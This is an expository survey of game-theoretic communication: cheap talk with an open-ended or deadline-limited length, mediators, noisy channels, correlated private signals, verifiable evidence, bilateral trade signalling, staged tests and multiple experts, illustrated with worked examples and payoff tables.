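### A job interview without a time limit

Forges (1990), in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, turned the figure into a job interview. An employer decides whether to hire an applicant and, if so, for which position. The applicant's type describes her taste for varied tasks, not how good she is. The following payoffs for such an interview reproduce the four frogs:

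| | Position 1 | Position 2 | No job | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, type 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Employer, if type 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Applicant, type 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Employer, if type 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Let p be the employer's probability that the applicant is type 1. The employer offers position 1 if p is above 0.8, position 2 between 0.6 and 0.8, no job between 0.4 and 0.6, position 3 between 0.2 and 0.4, and position 4 below 0.2.

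At first he thinks the types equally likely, so without talk he hires nobody. If the applicant simply names her type, she gets position 1 or 4, worth 6 to her and 10 to him, and she would get only 3 by lying. A longer conversation can give either type an expected payoff of 7:

1. They toss a coin jointly. Suppose it lands heads.
2. If the applicant is type 1, she admits it with probability 1/2 and takes position 1. Otherwise she says nothing, and p falls to 1/3.
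3. They toss again. On heads the talk ends, and he offers position 3.
4. On tails, a type 2 applicant admits her type with probability 3/4 and takes position 4. If she says nothing, p rises to 2/3.
5. They toss again. On heads the talk ends, and he offers position 2.
6. On tails, a type 1 applicant admits her type with probability 3/4 and takes position 1. If she says nothing, p falls to 1/3, and they return to step 3.

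If the first coin lands tails, they follow the same steps with the types exchanged. From step 3 onwards, the conversation follows the figure. The horizontal axis is p, and the vertical axis is type 1's expected payoff, from 4 to 10.

Checking type 1's incentives starts at step 6, where she gets 6 if she admits her type. If she stays silent, the next toss either gives her 4 or lets the talk continue, which is worth 8 to her, so she also expects 6. Continuing is worth 8 because, after she stays silent in step 4, the toss in step 5 gives her either 10 or a return to step 6, worth 6. Type 2 has the same payoffs in the opposite steps. Heads on the first coin gives types 1 and 2 payoffs of 6 and 8, and tails gives them 8 and 6, so each expects 7.

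No conversation with a fixed maximum length gives either type more than 6. With type 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and type 2's on the vertical axis, every outcome that such a conversation can reach when 0 < p ≤ 0.4 lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 10) and (6, 6). When 0.6 ≤ p < 1, the outcomes lie in the mirror image of this triangle. The two triangles meet only along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (6, 6), so no other outcome is possible at p = 1/2. The fictitious payoffs at p = 0 and p = 1 don't change this, because those outside the triangles can't be connected to any other outcome.

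The employer, however, expects only about 8.67 from the open-ended conversation, compared with 10 when the applicant names her type at once. Forges reports in her survey that Simon (2002) constructed a variant in which, before the applicant learns her type, both parties expect a higher payoff from talk without a deadline than from any talk with one.

### What a deadline does

The interview takes three and a half steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 22 is below one in a million. Even so, a limit of 22 steps would make the outcome impossible.

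Suppose both know that step 6 is the applicant's last chance to speak. If a type 1 applicant says nothing and the employer still thinks p is 1/3, he offers position 3, worth 4 to her. She would get 6 by admitting her type, so she always does. Silence then identifies type 2, who gets position 4, worth 6 to her instead of the 8 she expected in the original conversation. The toss in step 5 is therefore worth only 5 to type 2, the average of 4 and 6, so she always admits her type in step 4, which gives her 6. The same reasoning applies back to the first answer, where each type now reveals herself. The deadline helps the employer and hurts the applicant.

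The decorator's conversations are much less sensitive to a limit on the number of answers. With a bias of 1/8 or less, a limit of two answers loses nothing, and at b = 1/4 it loses at most about 0.00003 compared with longer straight talk. A limit of one answer would lose 0.0136. The last answer is credible by itself because a decorator with a very short job and one with a very long job don't want to be taken for each other. The interview has no such final step, since a partial admission is worthwhile only if more talk may follow.

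Vida and Forges found another reason to leave the length open, in games where both parties have private information and also receive private, correlated signals before they talk. A party that learned what it needed first could act on it before the other had learned anything. In their construction, the device that sends the signals therefore secretly picks one round for the real exchange, and the parties learn which round it was only afterwards. The talk is almost certain to end, but Vida and Forges give an example in which no fixed number of rounds is enough.

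None of these examples requires a conversation that never ends. Forges knows of no game with finitely many states and actions that requires one, although Aumann and Hart's theorem allows for such a game. Chen and colleagues describe the claim that no such game exists as an open conjecture.

The interview would still work if it could be cut off at a moment neither party can foresee. Suppose that each time the applicant stays silent, there is a 1 per cent chance that the telephone rings and the employer has to decide at once. He then makes the same offer as if the next toss had ended the talk. If the two lower the chance that the toss ends the talk from 1/2 to 49/99, the total chance that the talk ends is still 1/2, and every payoff stays the same.

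## When extra rounds add nothing, and what a mediator adds

Suppose again that the decorator wants the owner away two days longer than the job needs, a bias of 1/5. Krishna and Morgan's second conversation lowers the owner's expected loss from 0.0608 to 0.0569. A mediator can lower it to 0.0533, and no form of talk can lower it further. In some other games, a single report already gives one party or both as much as any conversation could.

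### A mediator who sometimes misleads

The mediator's plan is a fixed rule that gives the probability of recommending each action after each report. The plan is a communication equilibrium if the sender does best to report the true state when the receiver follows the recommendations, and the receiver does best to follow them when the sender is truthful. By the revelation principle, talk can achieve no more than the best such plan.

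At b = 1/5, the following plan reaches the limit:

1. The decorator privately tells the mediator whether the job needs less or more than two days.
2. If she says less, the mediator recommends two nights.
3. If she says more, the mediator recommends six nights with probability 15/16 and two nights with probability 1/16.

The owner hears "two nights" a quarter of the time. In four out of five of these cases the job is short and takes one day on average, and in the rest it is long and takes six on average. The average is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 6 = 2 days, so he is right to book two nights. When he hears "six nights", he knows the job needs more than two days, and the average is again six.

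A decorator with a two-day job wants him away for four days, which is equally far from two and six. If her job is shorter, she prefers two days and gets them for certain by telling the truth. If it is longer, she prefers six, and telling the truth gives her the best chance of getting them.

The false recommendations help because they raise the shortest booking to two nights, the length that a decorator with almost nothing to do wants. Because this lowest type then has no loss, the owner's expected loss falls to b(1 − b)/3, the minimum that Goltsman and colleagues established.

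The two could not produce the same error by themselves. A decorator with a long job strictly prefers six nights, so she would not choose to say "less" one time in sixteen. A public draw wouldn't work either, because the owner would see that the draw had caused the low recommendation and would book six nights anyway. The error has to occur after her report, without the owner seeing it.

For any bias b between 1/8 and 1/2, the same kind of plan works with a cut at (1 − 2b)/3 and a low recommendation of b. The mediator treats a high report as a low one with probability (8b − 1) / [8(1 + b)].

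| Bias b | Cut | Chance of a false low recommendation | Loss, best single report | Loss, conversation | Loss, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 2% | 0.0433 | 0.0430 | 0.0425 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 6% | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 10% | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 13% | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 0.0700 |

The chance of a false recommendation reaches zero at b = 1/8, the largest bias at which a conversation of limited length does as well as a mediator. At b = 0.4, a direct conversation of limited length conveys no information, but a mediator lowers the owner's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0800.

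From a bias of 1/2 upwards, even a mediator can't help. A higher type never gets a lower booking on average, or she and a lower type would want to exchange reports. The average booking over all types is 1/2, so the lowest type's average is at most 1/2. She wants b, which is at least that much, and her loss is therefore at least (b − 1/2)². Putting this into the formula from the longer conversations gives

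receiver's expected loss ≥ [b(1 − b) + (b − 1/2)²] / 3 = 1/12

which is his loss under babbling.

These limits apply only while the owner is free to ignore what he hears. Goltsman and colleagues also study arbitration, in which both parties commit to accept the third party's decision. Suppose the owner could bind himself to book whatever the decorator asked for, up to eight nights. At b = 1/5 she would ask for what she wanted, or eight nights if she wanted more, and his loss would be 0.0293. He would overbook by two nights for most jobs, but he would learn much more about them.

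### A noisy line

A noisy channel can replace the mediator. Forges says that Blume, Board and Kawamura proposed this in 2007, and that Goltsman and colleagues later showed it matches the best that mediated talk can achieve. In the version described in *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), the sender chooses a message, but with some fixed probability the receiver instead hears a number drawn at random between 0 and 1.

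Suppose b = 1/5 and the line fails one time in sixteen. A decorator whose job will take more than two days sends the number 1, and one with a shorter job sends a number picked at random. If the owner receives 1, he knows the job is long, because a random draw almost never lands exactly on 1. If he receives any other number, either the job is short or the line has garbled a report of a long one. He therefore books six nights if he receives 1 and two nights otherwise, with the same probabilities as under the mediator's plan.

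Any failure rate between zero and 2/7 (about 29 per cent), combined with the best cut for that rate, gives the owner a smaller expected loss than the best single report over a perfect line. This requires that both parties know the rate and that neither knows whether the line has failed on this occasion.

### Private signals before a single message

The decorator and the owner could also get help from a friend who never learns anything about the job. Before they talk, the friend gives each of them a card. The decorator's card shows one colour to say if the job is short and another to say if it is long, both picked at random from red, green and blue. The owner's card shows a single colour, which he should take to mean "long". Fifteen times out of sixteen, this is the decorator's colour for a long job. Otherwise, it is the colour missing from her card.

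She then says one colour. If it matches his card, he books six nights, and if it doesn't, he books two. If her job is short, the colour never matches. If her job is long, the colour fails to match one time in sixteen, and he can't tell such a failure from a short job. This reproduces the mediator's plan with a single message sent directly from her to him.

Forges proved in 1985 that private signals can replace a mediator in games with finitely many states and actions, one informed party and one decision-maker. If the parties first receive suitable signals, correlated with each other but not with the state, they need only a single message to achieve any outcome that a mediator can. She reports that Blume extended the result in 2012 to the mediator's best outcome in the uniform-quadratic model. Once the parties have such signals, they gain nothing from further rounds. The sender also keeps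 more privacy than with a mediator, because she doesn't have to tell a third party what she knows.

The signals must stay private. If the decorator saw the owner's card, she would name his colour whenever she had a long job, and the useful error would disappear. If the owner saw her card, he would understand every report and book six nights for every long job. A public draw, by contrast, helps them only if it comes between two reports.

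### Senders who want the same thing in every state

A sender has transparent motives when her payoff depends only on the receiver's action, as with a seller who earns the same from a sale whether or not the product suits the buyer. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that extra rounds of talk, however many, cannot raise the highest payoff such a sender can expect. Forges, citing them, adds that the receiver may still gain.

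With two states, the reason is fairly simple. Suppose a long conversation gives the sender an expected payoff of s, more than she could get without talk. Each disclosure has at least one message that does not lower the probability of state 1, and her expected payoff stays the same. Each draw has at least one result that does not lower her expected payoff, and the probability stays the same. If we follow these messages and results to the end of the talk, the receiver acts on a belief at least as high as the initial one, and the sender gets at least s. If we instead follow messages that do not raise the probability, the receiver acts on a belief no higher than the initial one, and the sender again gets at least s.

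A single report can lead to two such beliefs. If one of them gives the sender more than s, we can move it towards the initial belief, letting the receiver randomise wherever he is indifferent, until it gives her exactly s. She is then willing to send either message, so one report achieves what the long conversation did. When the sender's payoff depends on the state, the two beliefs must give her the same payoff in each state. This adjustment may not achieve that, which is why the job applicant could gain from a longer interview.

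Salamanca's example, in which private randomising by the receiver kept the sender indifferent, fits this case. The payoffs are:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, either state | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Receiver, state 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Receiver, state 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

As the probability of state 1 rises, the receiver's best action changes from B to C at 1/4, from C to A at 1/2 and from A to D at 3/4. The initial probability is 2/5, so without talk he chooses C, which gives the sender an expected payoff of 0 and the receiver 3.6.

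With the single report described earlier, the sender expects 2 and the receiver 3.8. (Forges's survey mistakenly gives the receiver 59/15, about 3.93, but the payoffs in the table give 3.8.) A mediator can raise both figures. If the sender reports state 1, the mediator recommends A with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4. If she reports state 2, the mediator recommends A or B with equal probability. Either report gives her an expected payoff of 2.5, so she has no reason to lie. When the receiver hears A, he considers the states equally likely and is willing to follow the recommendation. B reveals state 2 and D reveals state 1, and each is his best choice in that state. His expected payoff is 4.1. If the sender could commit to a test instead of using a mediator, she would expect 2.8, but the receiver would again expect 3.8.

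A different single report gives the receiver a higher expected payoff than this mediator does. In state 2, the sender imitates state 1 by sending the first message with probability only 2/9. After that message, the receiver assigns probability 3/4 to state 1 and is indifferent between A and D. If he chooses each with probability 1/2, the sender still gets 2 from either message, and the receiver's expected payoff is 4.33.

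A longer conversation gives him more still, without changing her payoff:

1. The sender gives the report just described. If she reveals state 2, the receiver chooses B.
2. Otherwise they toss a coin together. On heads he chooses A, and she gets 3.
3. On tails she reports again. In state 1 she says "one" with probability 8/9 and "two" otherwise. In state 2 she always says "two".
4. After "one" he chooses D. After "two" he gives state 1 a probability of 1/4 and chooses B or C with equal probability. She gets 1 on average from either message.

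The first message is therefore worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to her, the same as revealing state 2, and the receiver's expected payoff is about 4.56. He gains because on tails he learns more than he would from the single report.

| Form of communication | Most the sender can expect | Most the receiver can expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6 |
| One report | 2 | 4.33 |
| Several reports with public draws | 2 | at least 4.56 |
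| Mediator | 2.5 | 4.625 |

The sender's and receiver's highest payoffs with a mediator come from different plans. The plan that is best for the receiver gives the sender 2.125, so both do better with it than with any single report. Whoever chooses the plan decides how the sender and receiver divide the gain.

### When a mediator helps such a sender

Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, compare cheap talk, mediation and persuasion for senders with transparent motives. Persuasion here means that the sender can commit to a test of the true state, or that a mediator can check her report. In cheap talk, every belief that her messages produce must give her the same payoff. With a mediator, her payoff only has to be uncorrelated with the receiver's belief. If her payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought state 1 likely, she would always report state 1.

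In Salamanca's example, the mediator's recommendations lead to beliefs of 1/2, 1 and 0, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the sender gets 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying each belief's distance from 2/5 by its probability and her payoff gives

0.6 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0

so there is no correlation. The recommendation of D, worth only 1 to her, is the price of credibility. It comes only after a report of state 1 and so deters her from making that report falsely, which makes the favourable recommendation of A believable.

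Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator can help only if some line through the receiver's initial belief contains a nearby belief that gives the sender more than her best payoff from cheap talk and, further away in the same direction, a belief that gives her less. They also prove that a mediator who can't check the report never closes the whole gap between cheap talk and persuasion.

One of their examples is a platform that carries a seller's product. Two buyers want a general product and one wants a specialist product, and the seller knows which kind this one is. All three buy if the probability that it is a specialist product is between 1/3 and 2/3. Below that range only the first two buy, and above it only the third does. If the initial probability is 1/5, the seller can expect two sales by talking directly to the buyers.

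A platform can raise this to 2.33 by sometimes being vague. If the seller reports a specialist product, the platform reveals this one time in three. If the seller reports a general product, it reveals this two times in three. Otherwise it sends a message after which everybody buys. Either report then gives the seller 2.33 expected sales. If the platform could check the product, it could raise expected sales to 2.6. But if the initial probability is above 2/3, a platform that relies on the seller's word adds nothing. Direct talk then yields one sale, and no belief yields fewer, so the platform cannot deter lying with a message that lowers sales.

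### Only two actions

If the receiver has only two actions, neither party can gain from a mediator. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* proves this for any number of states and for preferences that may depend on the state. The proof also shows that one message is enough.

Suppose the owner must either move out for the whole ten days or stay at home. The decorator prefers him to move out for some jobs and to stay for others. Under any mediator's plan, all types of decorator who want him out must face the same chance that he moves out, because otherwise they would all make whichever report gave the highest chance. All types who want him to stay must likewise face a common, lower chance, so two probabilities specify the plan.

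If the owner gains on average within each group by taking the action she prefers, both do best when he always takes it, and she can achieve this by naming that action. If he would rather do the opposite in one of the groups, he will not follow any plan that makes his action depend on her report, so talk is useless to both, with or without a mediator.

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) uses a familiar example in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the initial probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor gets no convictions by talking, and since there are only two verdicts, a mediator wouldn't help. If he could commit to a test that always says "guilty" for the guilty and says it with probability 3/7 for the innocent, the judge would convict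 60 per cent of the time. Neither extra rounds nor a mediator would let him make that commitment.

A mediator can still matter to a third person. In an example from *The Value of Mediation*, two states are equally likely, and both parties want the first action in the first state and the second action in the second. A mediator always recommends the second action in the second state, but also recommends it half the time in the first. The receiver loses twice as much from taking the second action in the first state as from taking the first action in the second, so he is only just willing to follow a recommendation of the second action. If he does, he makes the more harmful mistake a quarter of the time, which matters to anyone who profits from it.

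Without a mediator, the receiver never takes the second action in the first state. He takes it only if he thinks the second state has a probability of at least 2/3. A sender in the first state can always choose messages that don't raise this probability above its initial 1/2, and it is in her interest to do so. The mediator's plan benefits an outsider but leaves the sender and receiver no better off, so they have no reason to employ the mediator.

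With three actions, a mediator can help both parties. The same paper gives an example with three equally likely states arranged in a circle. The sender gets 1 if the action matches the state, and the receiver gets 1 if it matches the next state around the circle. A mediator who recommends each of these two actions with equal probability gives both parties an expected payoff of 1/2. The paper proves that both get less in any conversation without a mediator, however long.

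### Talk between people who both have something to reveal

Two pedestrians who meet face to face both want to avoid a collision, but each has a private reason for preferring the left or the right. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values (Extended Working Paper Version)* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2021) studies this kind of problem. A pedestrian of type u gets u if both go right, 1 − u if both go left and nothing if they collide. Before moving, the pedestrians send each other messages at the same time.

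These games have many equilibria, including some in which people reveal how strongly they care and then often collide. Heller and Kuzmics keep only the equilibria that the two people would not jointly abandon if they could talk again. In all of them, both people reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly. They choose the side they both prefer, and still coordinate on one side if their preferences differ. One simultaneous exchange of "left" or "right" achieves this, and further rounds add nothing.

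The conclusion depends on discarding the other equilibria. It doesn't extend to the decorator's conversation, which the two would want to reopen each time it stopped.

Competing firms may need a mediator to share any information at all. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies firms that set prices while each has private information about its own business. If that information is about demand, and prices without communication would exceed the firms' common production cost, public messages reveal nothing. This is because each firm wants its rivals to charge more, and its message affects their prices but not what it learns from them.

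A mediator can make what a firm learns depend on what it reports. When all firms report low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports high demand learns nothing from the mediator, but its rivals charge more on average than if it had reported low demand. Dai and Merotto show that an informative plan exists only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. If the firms' private information is about costs instead, no mediator can get them to reveal anything. A high-cost firm wants to charge more but gains less from its rivals' high prices because its margin is smaller. The rewards needed for honest reports therefore conflict with the prices firms would choose after making them.

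### What the randomness costs

Kamenica and Lin show that in games with finitely many states and actions, leaving aside coincidental payoffs, a sender benefits from being able to commit exactly when the best test she could commit to gives random results in some state. The prosecutor's test does, since it clears the innocent only some of the time. If the sender's best test gives a definite result in every state, an ordinary report can do as well, and she needs neither a binding promise nor a draw. With two actions and a large number of states, she can do without commitment for about a quarter of all possible preferences.

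Randomness also makes cheap-talk outcomes inefficient. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) compare equilibria with every outcome that would be possible if honesty were no problem and somebody chose an action for each state. They prove that in finite games, again leaving aside coincidental payoffs, whenever a cheap-talk outcome involves any randomness, some other outcome would be better for one party and no worse for the other. In Salamanca's example, the first single report sometimes leads to C in state 1, where both parties would prefer A.

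The decorator's original conversation, at a bias of 1/10, has the same defect. If the job takes between two and four days, the owner books three nights or six, depending on the draw. The owner and the decorator would both lose less on average if the owner always booked the probability-weighted mean, about four and a third nights. But without the risk, decorators with slightly shorter jobs would exaggerate.

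## Checkable evidence, staged tests and several informants

In the owner's conversations with the decorator, he sometimes has to act on a poor answer, because only that risk keeps her from exaggerating. He could also protect himself by asking her for proof, controlling what she knows when she speaks, or consulting another informant. The order of the steps matters for each of these methods, though not always for the same reason as in plain talk.

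### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Suppose the sender can prove the state if she wishes, for instance by producing a document. She can't prove anything false, but she can keep the document to herself. Forges and Koessler based their example, in which a coin toss comes between a vague message and the proof, on these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
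|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Receiver, state 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Sender, state 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Receiver, state 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The states are equally likely at first. As the probability of state 1 rises, the receiver's best choice moves from action 1 to action 5, switching at probabilities of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. Without information he chooses action 3, which gives him 7 and her 0.

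Words alone can't improve on this. If the receiver believed her, the sender would gain by lying in either state, getting 5 instead of 2 in state 1 and 6 instead of 1 in state 2. Vaguer claims fail for the same reason. When the receiver leans towards state 1, he takes action 4 or 5, and both are worth more to a sender in state 2. Forges and Koessler note that neither unlimited talk nor a mediator would help.

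Proof makes honesty possible even with a single message. If the receiver answers silence with action 3, the sender prefers to prove the state, which gives her 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The receiver then gets 10, his maximum.

She can do a little better by sometimes withholding proof. In state 1 she proves the state with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays silent, and in state 2 she always stays silent. After silence, the receiver assigns state 1 a probability of 2/5 and is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If he then takes action 2 with probability 2/3, she gets a payoff of 2 in either state, which is the most she can get with a single message. His payoff falls to 7.5.

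The longer conversation gives her 3 in either state. After the vague message that points to state 1, he takes action 4 if the coin lands heads, and she has to prove the state if it lands tails.

Having to produce the proof is the bad outcome of that gamble. If she never had to produce it, she would always send the message pointing to state 1, which would be worth 4 or 5 to her, compared with 3 for the other message.

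After tails she would rather withhold the proof, because she would prefer another action 4. She produces it because the receiver would respond to silence with action 3. That response is reasonable only if unexpected silence makes him think the two states are about equally likely. If he still believed state 1 was three times as likely as state 2, he would take action 4 and she would never prove anything. The two must therefore also agree beforehand on how he will interpret silence.

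| Communication | Sender, state 1 | Sender, state 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Proof at once | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| One message, proof sometimes withheld | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Vague message, coin, then proof | 3 | 3 | 8.31 |
| Mediator who sees the proof | 3.9 | 4.2 | 7.25 |

Both types of sender gain from late proof, and according to Forges and Koessler, a longer conversation would not give either type more than 3. But they put the receiver's payoff from late proof at 133/16, well below the 10 he gets from immediate proof. A receiver who can set the rules should therefore ask for the proof first.

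The last row shows the plan with the highest average payoff for the sender. She proves the state privately to a mediator, who recommends action 4 nine times out of ten in state 1 and six times out of ten in state 2, and action 2 the rest of the time. If she brings no proof, the mediator recommends action 3. A mediator did not help when she could only talk, because she would have lied to the mediator too. Now she can only withhold proof, which would give her a payoff of zero.

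A receiver who asks for proof doesn't always get it. He needs a response to silence that the sender dislikes in every state and that he would be willing to choose. In another of Forges and Koessler's examples, he chooses between two actions. The first gives the sender 3 in either state, and the second gives her 4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. He prefers the first if he is sure of state 1 and the second if he is sure of state 2, so proving the state gives her 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If he answers silence with the first action, she stays silent in state 2. If he answers with the second, or with any mixture of the two, she stays silent in state 1. A third action that is bad for both of them would deter her from staying silent, but he would never want to take it.

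Proof also changes the general rule for long talk. Without proof, a disclosure that rules out a state must be unattractive to a sender who is in that state and lies. Once proof rules out the state, the sender cannot be in it, so this condition disappears. Instead, every type that remains possible must expect at least as much from continuing as from silence. Forges and Koessler show that this must be checked during the conversation as well as at the start.

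### A seller and a buyer who both disclose

Both sides of a negotiation may have private information. Suppose a seller's cost is 0 or 2, with equal probability, and a buyer values the item at 6 with probability 1/3 and at 3 otherwise. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts it or walks away. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade*, Mao, Paes Leme and Wang (2021) let the two exchange signals before the seller names her price. Each decides how much a signal will reveal but must report its result truthfully. This assumes more than Forges and Koessler do, since their expert can look at her evidence and then decide whether to show it.

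Without signals, a low-cost seller charges 3 and a high-cost seller charges 6. A high-cost seller therefore doesn't sell to a low-value buyer, although both would gain from trading at a price between 2 and 3.

If only the buyer sends a signal, his best signal leads the seller to believe that a high value has probability 1/2 in one case out of three and 1/4 in the other two. At 1/4, both types of seller are willing to charge 3. At 1/2, a low-cost seller still charges 3, but a high-cost seller charges 6 and may lose a worthwhile sale. The buyer could prevent this by revealing more, but then he would sometimes pay 6 to a seller who would have accepted 3.

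Now the seller goes first. She reveals a low cost half the time and never reveals a high one. If she reveals a low cost, the buyer stays silent and pays 3. If she reveals nothing, he considers a high cost twice as likely as a low one. A high-value buyer then admits his value one time in three and pays 6, and in all other cases the price is 3. Every worthwhile sale takes place. The buyer is just as well off with this signal as with his earlier one, because he now has less hope of a bargain from a low-cost seller.

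| Signals | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| Buyer only | 2.17 | 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Seller, then buyer | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

The reverse order would achieve no more than the buyer's signal alone. After the buyer has sent his signal, he only has to decide whether the price is below his own value, and nothing the seller reveals about her cost can affect that decision.

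Mao and colleagues prove that if talks reach a point after which further rounds would add nothing, no worthwhile sale is being lost. Suppose some were still being lost at that point. The seller could prove her exact cost without lowering her expected profit, since her price already depends on her true cost. The buyer could then choose a signal that makes every worthwhile sale happen, leaves her profit unchanged and gives him the whole gain. Further rounds would therefore have added something. Mao and colleagues extend this argument to any finite number of rounds.

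Two rounds are always enough when the buyer has only two possible values, however many possible costs the seller has, but they may not be enough when the buyer has three. In one example, the buyer's value is 3, 6 or 12 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 with probability 4/5 and 2 otherwise. The total gain is 5.47 without signals, 6.27 after one round and 6.53 after two, compared with 6.6 under efficient trade. Mao and colleagues conjectured that a finite number of rounds is enough whenever both sides have finitely many types, but did not prove it.

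### A sender who learns in steps

So far, the decorator has known the length of the job from the start. Suppose instead that she has to run tests to find out. The owner chooses the tests, but only the decorator sees the results. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) proposes a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each showing whether the state is above some cut-off. The sender reports each result before the next test. If she is biased upward, each cut-off must be lower than the one before.

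Take a decorator who wants the owner away two days longer than the job needs, so that b = 1/5. Two tests are enough to show how the method works:

1. The first test shows her whether the job needs more than eight days. If she says it does, the owner books nine nights, whatever she says later.
2. If she says it doesn't, the second test shows her whether the job needs more than four days. The owner books six nights if she says yes and two if she says no.

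If the first result is "more than eight", she would like eleven nights on average but can get at most nine, so she tells the truth.

If the result is "eight or less", she knows only that the job takes between zero and eight days. The average is four, so she would like about six nights. If she claimed more than eight, she would be stuck with nine, and her expected loss would be 14.3 squared days, compared with 5.3 if she tells the truth and waits for the second test.

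If the second test shows that the job needs between four and eight days, she would like eight nights on average, but she has already given up the chance of nine, so she tells the truth and gets six. If the test shows four days or less, she would like four nights on average, which is halfway between two and six, so she is willing to tell the truth.

The falling order matters because it leaves the decorator fewer possible claims as she learns more. If the owner asked about four days first and eight days second, a decorator who had learned that the job needs between four and eight days could still claim more than eight. She would lie, because nine nights would be closer to what she wants than six. A single test that showed her all three ranges at once would give her the same reason to lie.

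Ivanov proves that this works for any number of falling cut-offs, provided they are not too low. Suppose a test shows that the state is below the cut-off c. With a uniform prior, the state then averages c/2 and the sender's ideal action averages c/2 + b. If she falsely said "above", the action would be higher than c. When c is at least 4b, that action is more than b away from her average ideal, while an action fixed at c/2 is exactly b away, so she would prefer the fixed action to lying. Telling the truth is better still, because the later tests will bring the action closer to the state.

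One more cut-off can go below 4b, because a sender who knows that the state is very low also has a lower ideal action. The best place for it is 2b, which is four days in the example. Above 4b, the owner can put the cut-offs as close together as he likes and learn the state almost exactly. His expected loss then approaches 4b³/3.

| What the decorator knows and how she reports, b = 1/5 | Owner's expected loss |
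|---|---|
| Knows the job, one report | 0.0608 |
| Knows the job, two rounds with a draw | 0.0569 |
| Knows the job, mediator | 0.0533 |
| One test with three results (cuts at two and eight days) | 0.0193 |
| Two tests, at eight days and then four | 0.0113 |
| Many tests, from the top down | 0.0107 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the decorator partly ignorant. She has less reason to lie when she knows only a range, because a lie that would suit one job in the range would be much too large for another. Staging the tests then roughly halves the remaining loss. With a bias of one day, many tests would reduce the loss to 0.0013, compared with 0.0300 for the best conversation with a decorator who already knows the job.

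None of this works if the decorator knows everything at the start. If she knows the job needs seven days, she wants nine nights, and she can get exactly nine by claiming that the first test showed more than eight. For a fully informed sender, the two reports are two answers with no draw between them, and are worth no more than a single report.

Partial knowledge can have the same effect. Ivanov writes that a sender who privately knows whether the state is above some level would still report truthfully, but this can't hold for every level. Suppose the decorator already knows that the job needs more than five days. If the first test shows no more than eight, she knows the job needs five to eight days and would like eight and a half nights on average. She would then claim that the test showed more than eight.

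The owner doesn't have to commit to the planned tests. If he changes them, the decorator can answer with babble from then on, so he gains nothing by the change. But he must be able to keep her from learning more on her own. Ivanov suggests defence procurement as an application. The military tends to favour expensive weapons, and Congress wants to know the highest temperature at which a weapon will work. Congress could order field tests at lower and lower temperatures, with a report after each.

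In *Dynamic learning and strategic communication* (Ivanov, 2016), the receiver selects an experiment in each period and can get perfect information from the expert. The schedule is fixed from the start. Ivanov says that in his earlier scheme, which had the same result, each new test depended heavily on the sender's previous reports, and a little private knowledge could make the scheme collapse.

### Asking a second expert

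Suppose a plasterer has also seen the walls and knows exactly how long the job will take. Like the decorator, she wants the owner to stay away a day longer than necessary. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed but biased experts, the second of whom hears the first one's report. They prove that he cannot always learn the exact state. If both experts are biased in the same direction, he does no better with both than with the less biased one alone.

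A five-day job shows why full honesty fails. If the owner believed exact reports, the decorator could say "five and a half". The plasterer would like six nights, so she would rather confirm the exaggeration than correct it. The owner can't persuade her to correct it by offering a slightly longer booking, because she would also ask for that booking when the job really did need five and a half days.

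An expert with the opposite bias is more useful. Suppose the owner's brother has also seen the walls, but is paying half the hotel bill and wants one night fewer than the job needs. The owner could let him object to the decorator's report of "five and a half", and book only three and a half nights if he does. If the job needs five days, the brother wants four nights and will object, so the decorator's exaggeration backfires. If it needs five and a half, he wants four and a half nights, which is one night away from either booking, so he is willing to let her report stand.

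This fails for very short jobs. If the decorator claims one day for a job that needs almost no time, an objection would have to lead to a booking of minus one night. A milder penalty, such as no nights at all, would tempt the brother to object even when the decorator was telling the truth. Krishna and Morgan show that consulting two experts with opposite biases always helps, and that adding a round in which the first expert can answer the second may lead to full disclosure.

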